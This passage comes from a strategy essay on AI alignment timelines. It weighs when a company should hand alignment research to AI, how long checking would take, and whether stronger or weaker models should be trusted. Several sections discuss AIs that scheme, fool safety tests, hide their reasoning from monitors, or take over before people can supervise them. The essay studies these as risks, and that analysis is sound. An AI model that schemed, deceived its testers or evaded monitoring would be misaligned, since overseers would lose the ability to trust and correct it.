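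A further assumption is that the risk falls smoothly. Suppose the 33 months of work in the first estimate would cut the risk from 50% to 5%. If the risk falls steadily, it halves about every ten months, and the best wait under a treaty is about 23 months. Developers would then go ahead ten months before the work was finished, with a risk of roughly 10%, and the overall chance of success would be 75%. But if people can't use any of the research until they have finished checking it, waiting only 23 months would not reduce the risk. The choice is then between going ahead at once, with a 50% chance of success, and waiting the full 33 months, with a 73% chance. Waiting is still clearly better, even though the treaty has more time to fail.

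### Asking people how much a lead is worth

The weakest part of these calculations is k, the rate at which extra time reduces the risk. In an online debate between supporters of Plan A and of a complete halt, a defender of Plan A, apparently Larsen, said that what matters is how the chance of successful alignment changes with years of lead. He said his group was trying to survey the thinkers it most respected about this. He expected substantial gains from years or decades of lead instead of none. No survey results seem to have appeared by November 2026.

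Even a small survey would help, because the answers would convert directly into k. If the typical respondent put the risk at 50% with no lead and 25% with a two-year lead, the risk would halve every two years and the simple rule would give a wait of about two and a half years. Answers for several lengths of lead would also show whether most of the gain comes in the first months, as Bostrom assumes. But respondents may imagine that a world with a long lead is also more careful in other ways, as in Greenblatt's estimates. The survey would have to ask them to change only the time and keep the company, its safety budget and its security the same.

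## Whether a short or uneven period is still worth planning for

A company that slows down alone will probably have less time than alignment bootstrapping needs. Its human-level period may last only months, and AI may not learn to do the hardest part of alignment research until near the end. Preparing for such a period is still worthwhile if partial work lowers the risk. Redwood Research expects it would, because the chance of a good handoff should rise steadily as AI becomes better aligned, even if nobody can say how much alignment is enough.

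### What one, three or twelve months would allow

The table uses rates from earlier examples, in which AI thinks 50 times faster than a person, each experiment runs for three days and depends on the one before, and people check research ten times as fast as they could do it themselves.

| What fits into the period | 1 month | 3 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking that AI does in sequence | 4 years' worth | 12.5 years' worth | 50 years' worth |
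| Experiments, one after another | 9 | 29 | 116 |
| Research that people can check | 10 months' worth | 2.5 years' worth | 10 years' worth |

With one month, a company can do little more than run tests it prepared earlier, choose among existing safety methods, and decide whether to trust the new model. Nothing the AI invents in that month will reach a production model in time, since even the optimistic example allowed three months for adoption.

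With three months, the company could also give the AI a serious trial. Redwood Research suggests that a trial could last about a fifth as long as the AI's work after the handoff. If that work will take three months, the trial would take 18 days and cover about two and a half years of thinking at human speed. People would then only have to assume that the AI behaves equally well over a period five times longer. Grading the trial is harder than running it, because when a project has no score, people may need many months to judge several years' worth of work.

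With twelve months, AI could spend nine on research, leaving three for adoption. People could check about seven and a half years' worth of results, enough for the four-year workload in the invented timeline but far too little for a 25-year one. Redwood Research expects testing to be "a huge mess" if people have only a few months for it, because testing depends on human judgement that AI can't replace until people trust AI.

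Some preparation, such as setting up monitoring, is useful whether the period is short or long. Writing tests now for future models' conceptual work is useful mostly if the period is short. With three years, a company could write better tests after seeing the new model, but with three months it would have to use whatever was ready. Unpublished research is a good source of test questions because the answers can't have been in the AI's training data. Redwood Research says the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has some, as does CLR, which studies how AI could cause suffering on a vast scale.

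Companies can also prepare by setting a rule for when to hand over alignment research to AI in an emergency. Redwood Research describes the point at which trusting the AI looks better than every alternative, and warns that handing over at that point may be extremely risky when time is running out. A company that hasn't discussed how much risk it would accept will have to decide during the emergency.

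### The argument for an early handoff

The blogger who guessed that 25 to 125 years of work remain used that guess to explain why Greenblatt favours an early handoff. The company in question means well and has a lead of 1 to 12 months. Its AIs do well on work that people can check, and tests have found no serious misalignment. Either the AIs are sound apart from occasional odd behaviour, or they are scheming and have fooled the tests. The argument then goes as follows:

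1. The work is 100 to 500 times as long as the time available.
2. AI that matches human experts at conceptual research could work that fast. A noticeably weaker AI couldn't, however many copies ran, because nobody can easily divide conceptual work into pieces that it could handle.
3. People can't check work at that speed. To keep the chance of losing control to a scheming AI down to about 5%, they would have to follow its reasoning and learn its new techniques, which is roughly as hard as doing the research. Methods such as debate might allow a tenfold speed-up, but not a hundredfold one.
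4. The company therefore has to let the AI work without waiting for checks, which leaves no protection if the AI is scheming.
5. It should choose the weakest AI that can do the job, because a weaker AI is worse at fooling tests and probably less likely to scheme.
6. Stopping at a weaker AI also saves some of the lead. The company can spend part of that time on more tests, but it has to keep enough for the AI to do the work.

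The blogger warns that a company that delays too long can keep needing a faster AI than the one it has. For example, suppose a company has a six-month lead, 100 years of work left and an AI that speeds up the work 400 times. The AI needs three months, so the company can spend the other three on testing. If it tests for four months instead, it has two left and needs a speed-up of 600. It spends one of those months training a larger model with a speed-up of 800, but it now needs 1,200 to finish in the month that remains. Training a still larger model would use up that month. Each new model is also more capable of scheming and has had less testing.

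Redwood Research doubts that speed is a good reason to choose a stronger AI. People will need at least a few months to make the handoff safe whether the AI works 20 or 500 times faster than they do, so those months matter more than the AI's speed. This is true for a small workload. At 20 times the human pace, four years of work take about ten weeks, but 25 years of work take 15 months, which is too long for a company with a three-month lead. An AI that people already trust might shorten that time by building a faster successor.

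Companies may prefer closely supervising a strong AI to trusting a weaker one, because it can feel safer. Redwood Research worries that they will keep raising capabilities while putting off the work that a safe handoff requires.

### Where the argument could fail

The blogger lists many possible failures, but the size of the workload seems to matter most. If the work would take only ten times as long as the lead lasts, a tenfold speed-up, at which people can still check the work, is enough, and the company has no reason to give up checking.

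Larger models might also be less likely to scheme. Much scheming could come from badly designed training tasks, and a larger model that learns from fewer examples could train on a small set that people graded carefully. In that case, stopping at a weaker model would be a mistake.

An early handoff also gives up the chance that something else will remove the danger. In the blogger's model, a catastrophe after one month is no worse than one after six, but in the other five months governments might step in or the rival might suffer a setback. If the chance of this were 5% a month, waiting five months would give the company a 23% chance of never having to take the risk.

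When to stop also depends on who might misuse the AI. A rival that steals a weaker model gains less, which favours stopping early. But if a company's own leaders might use AI to seize power, AI with good strategic judgement may help them, and supervision won't stop people who can change the safeguards.

The argument assumes that a leading company will be willing to slow down. The blogger thinks it's quite plausible that none will be, and doubts that anyone should act on such a long chain of guesses. Simple rules, such as being transparent and avoiding actions likely to directly cause a catastrophe, may be a better guide.

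### When the last skill arrives late

An early handoff requires AI that is good at conceptual research, and AI may master coding and experiments well before that. The period in which it can do all of alignment research starts only when it acquires the last skill the work requires:

length of the full period = date the period ends − date the last necessary skill arrives

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, tried to estimate how far apart AI would gain different research skills. He expected AI to do nearly all clearly specified technical alignment work, such as running tests on a new model, within 6 to 12 months of March 2026. He thought well-scoped theory might follow empirical machine learning by another 6 to 12 months.

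Africa's evidence for that gap was thin. The best models then solved about half the problems in both the easier tiers of FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, and a difficult set of programming tasks. From this he concluded that well-defined theory was about as hard for AI as open-ended engineering. But the best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier had risen from about 10% to 37.5% in a few months, so the gap may be shorter than he estimated for problems already stated precisely.

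His figure doesn't cover formalization, which means turning a vague worry into a precise question, for example by defining deception well enough to be confident that a test for it measures the right thing. Africa expected AI to make people perhaps twice as fast at this, and thought it wouldn't replace them before about September 2027. He gave the same limit for strategic judgement. He wrote that three of his team's five research programmes had yet to find the right precise questions.

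An invented example shows what could happen if AI becomes able to do alignment theory 6 to 12 months after it can do nearly all empirical alignment research. AI can do the empirical research in month 0, and people lose the ability to supervise it in month 14. The remaining work would take people eight years for the empirical part and four years for the theory. AI does each kind of work 20 times faster than people once it can do it, and until then people do the theory at their usual speed. A finished method takes three months to adopt. The example leaves out the time needed for checking.

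| AI learns to do theory in | AI can do all the research for | Research finished in | Method in use by |
|---|---|---|---|
| month 0 | 14 months | month 5 | month 8 |
| month 6 | 8 months | month 8 | month 11 |
| month 12 | 2 months | month 14 | month 17, too late |
| month 15 or later | no time | unfinished | never |

The empirical work takes less than five months in every case, and after that the company waits for theory. If AI learns theory in month 12, doubling its speed saves less than one month, while learning theory six months sooner saves nearly six months.

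AI may not need every skill to take over alignment research. Redwood Research expects it to make up for some weaknesses with its strengths. Africa reports that some optimists consider strategic judgement unnecessary, because many independent pieces of checkable evidence could add up to a convincing case that a system is safe. If they are right, the useful period starts before AI has every skill. But Africa also reports that Google DeepMind's research on debate has gone slowly despite strong teams and access to AI tools, partly because the juries in its debates agreed with one another too often.

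Uneven ability could also delay the end of the period. A reader of the blogger's post argued that an AI excellent at a few things is less frightening than one equally good at everything. But a takeover might not require the skill the AI lacks. Redwood Research thinks it possible, though unlikely, that AI will take over before it can do all the safety work.

### Training conceptual reasoning early

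If AIs are likely to become good at theory last, developers could train them for it sooner. The blogger supports this because a company could then stop at a smaller model with the same conceptual ability as a larger one. The smaller model would be less capable of scheming, and the company would have more time to test it. Commercial pressure is unlikely to produce this training, because customers can't compare AIs on research that takes ten years to judge, and good training examples are scarce and hard to score.

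In the example, suppose training brings theory forward from month 12 to month 9. The AI finishes the research in month 11, and the method is in use by month 14, just in time. If the same training also brings forward by a month the point when the AI becomes too capable to supervise, the method is late again. The gain depends on improving conceptual work faster than general ability, which is why Redwood Research prefers to strengthen narrow skills such as philosophical reasoning.

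Researchers could measure progress through forecasting. They could withhold recent events from an AI's training data, give it large resources, and ask it to predict them. Redwood Research would avoid training the AI on forecasting beforehand, so that the exercise tests whether it can organize a difficult, unfamiliar inquiry by itself. Researchers could also work out what different styles of reasoning would have predicted in the past, which is rarely possible with people because few who reason in a given way have recorded their predictions. But on philosophical questions there may be no better standard than human opinion, and an AI trained on that may learn to copy human mistakes.

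Better reasoning could also help an AI to scheme. The blogger expects only part of the improvement to carry over, since a schemer also has to hide its thoughts from monitors. But one reader thought better conceptual reasoning would make scheming more likely, about in proportion, for two kinds of AI. The first has aims that conflict with people's but isn't reflective enough to realize it. The second has aims that look good until it pursues them very hard.

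Another reader leaned towards doing the training soon, while models still reason in text that people can read and are bad at hiding a plan. The training might also give everyone better advice, including advice to slow down. But the reader worried that it would speed up progress towards AI capable of taking over, and remained undecided.

The benefit depends on what the company does with the improvement. If it keeps training until a fixed date, it ends up with a model of the same size that is better at scheming. If it never hands alignment research over to AI, the research is still limited by how fast people check results, and the extra ability mostly adds risk.

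### Doing the checkable work first

Carlsmith's proposal to start with research that experiments can test makes good use of the months before AI learns theory. In the example, that research takes the first five months. It shortens the total time only if the results help AI learn theory sooner or help people judge theory faster. Otherwise, a company whose AI learns theory in month 12 has thousands of AI researchers with little essential work for the seven months before then.

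Waiting can make some conceptual work easier to check. In an online discussion, one commenter pointed out that a strategy memo nobody can judge today may be easy to judge in six months, once its predictions have come true or failed. A company with a year could collect such memos in the first month and grade them halfway through, but three months would be too short. Another commenter replied that waiting often doesn't resolve the question. Experts may still disagree after two years about whether a claim about the inside of a neural network rests on a sound concept.

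People can also work on the theory while AI does the experiments. Africa wants funders to shift from paying mainly for the ability to carry out experiments to supporting researchers who are good at finding precise questions and choosing directions. In the example, if AI learns to do theory during the period, an extra year of human theory work saves only about 18 days, the time AI would take to do the same work. If AI doesn't learn in time, the extra year provides a quarter of all the theory needed. Human theory work is therefore useful mainly in case AI fails to learn to do theory.

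### Reasons not to plan around a short period

A detailed plan may make a company overconfident. Redwood Research thinks a rushed company probably won't be sure of reaching any standard that could plausibly be enough, and doesn't expect behavioural tests to provide much assurance. Managers who complete every item in the plan may still feel they have done what safety requires.

Planning could also help companies justify racing. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* is a plan for an imaginary responsible developer called Magma, whose only objective is to reduce risks on the scale of an AI takeover, even if this means doing dangerous things. Real companies also want revenue and status. One of them could use Magma's reasoning, that a careful developer must build dangerous AI because others will, without sharing its objective. Redwood Research doesn't offer the plan as a justification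 for companies, but it can't prevent them from using it as one.

People preparing for a rushed handoff could instead be trying to prevent the rush. Redwood Research itself calls buying more time "highly preferable". In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo considers loss of control more likely than not if the race continues, because progress would be too fast and AI's work too complex for people to understand. He thinks better preparation inside one company would slightly improve poor odds, and an agreement forbidding rapid AI-driven acceleration would help much more.

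### Replies

Preparing for a short period can help lengthen it. In a February 2026 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra said that if AI had automated AI research and radical superintelligence were 6, 12 or 18 months away, she would move as much AI labour as possible from building stronger AI to protecting people against it. A leading company that did this alone could fall behind, but a clear public warning might allow all the companies to do it together.

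That requires evidence that arrives early and convinces sceptics. Cotra would like companies to publish their best internal benchmark scores every three months, including those of unreleased models. She would also like to know what share of code changes AI both writes and reviews, since this shows how much authority people have given up. She doubts that benchmarks alone would make anyone raise the alarm, because models keep reaching the maximum scores. Faster discovery inside a company would be clearer evidence, but it would come late. Some of what she wanted has since appeared. Anthropic has published its index of AI-led research, and METR has published its estimate of the company's pace, though without much of the evidence.

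Cotra also prefers public reports to confidential ones, since a small government office might not interpret the evidence quickly or persuade anyone to act on it. Companies have reasons to resist public reporting, because news of fast progress attracts competitors and news of slow progress worries investors.

People could have more influence over a short human-level period than over a longer one that comes later. Two researchers compared futures in which AI automates its own development in 2027, 2035 and 2045. Earlier automation probably means a faster rise to superintelligence, and so a shorter human-level period. But people who worry about AI takeover have closer ties to the leading companies now than they are likely to have in ten years, so an idea they develop today has a better chance of adoption.

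But the two researchers also guessed that, if AI doesn't take over, the long-run future would be about 30% to 50% better with automation in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a tiny group is less likely to seize extreme power when change is slower. On these figures, work aimed at 2027 has to cut the risk of AI takeover by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to be worth as much as a one-point cut in 2035. If automation is also half as likely in 2027 as in 2035, the cut has to be 2.6 to 3 points.

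They think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet the 30% to 50% standard. Funders probably don't, because a short period leaves little time to hire people or start organizations. With more time, funders can pay for both, and later for large numbers of AI researchers.

### Which conditions favour each side

A rough calculation shows when Greenblatt's advice to work mainly on cases with little political will makes sense. Suppose a research group thinks there is a 50% chance that the period will be short, and that its work would cut the risk of takeover by five percentage points if so. The work then cuts the risk by 2.5 points on average. Greenblatt puts the risk at 7% with strong international cooperation and 75% when almost nobody tries. If those are the only alternatives, the group would have to raise the chance of an agreement by about 3.7 percentage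 points to reduce the risk as much by campaigning. A few engineers probably couldn't do that, but people who advise heads of government might.

The required increase is larger if there would still be a careful leading company without an agreement, since the agreement would then remove less risk. It is also larger if some of the 68-point difference comes from the caution of a world able to cooperate rather than from the agreement itself. Both possibilities favour technical preparation, provided the group's five-point figure is realistic. That figure should be close to zero if no leading company would delay its next model to use the results.

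The size of the workload matters as much as politics. If only a few months' worth of research remains, an ordinary safety team will probably finish without special preparation. If a few years' worth remains, having tests, people and chips ready could decide whether a company with a one-year lead succeeds. If 25 years' worth remains, people can't check it all in one year, so the company has to rely on the AI's judgement or gain much more time. Preparation then helps mainly by showing whether the tests for scheming are good enough to justify that reliance.
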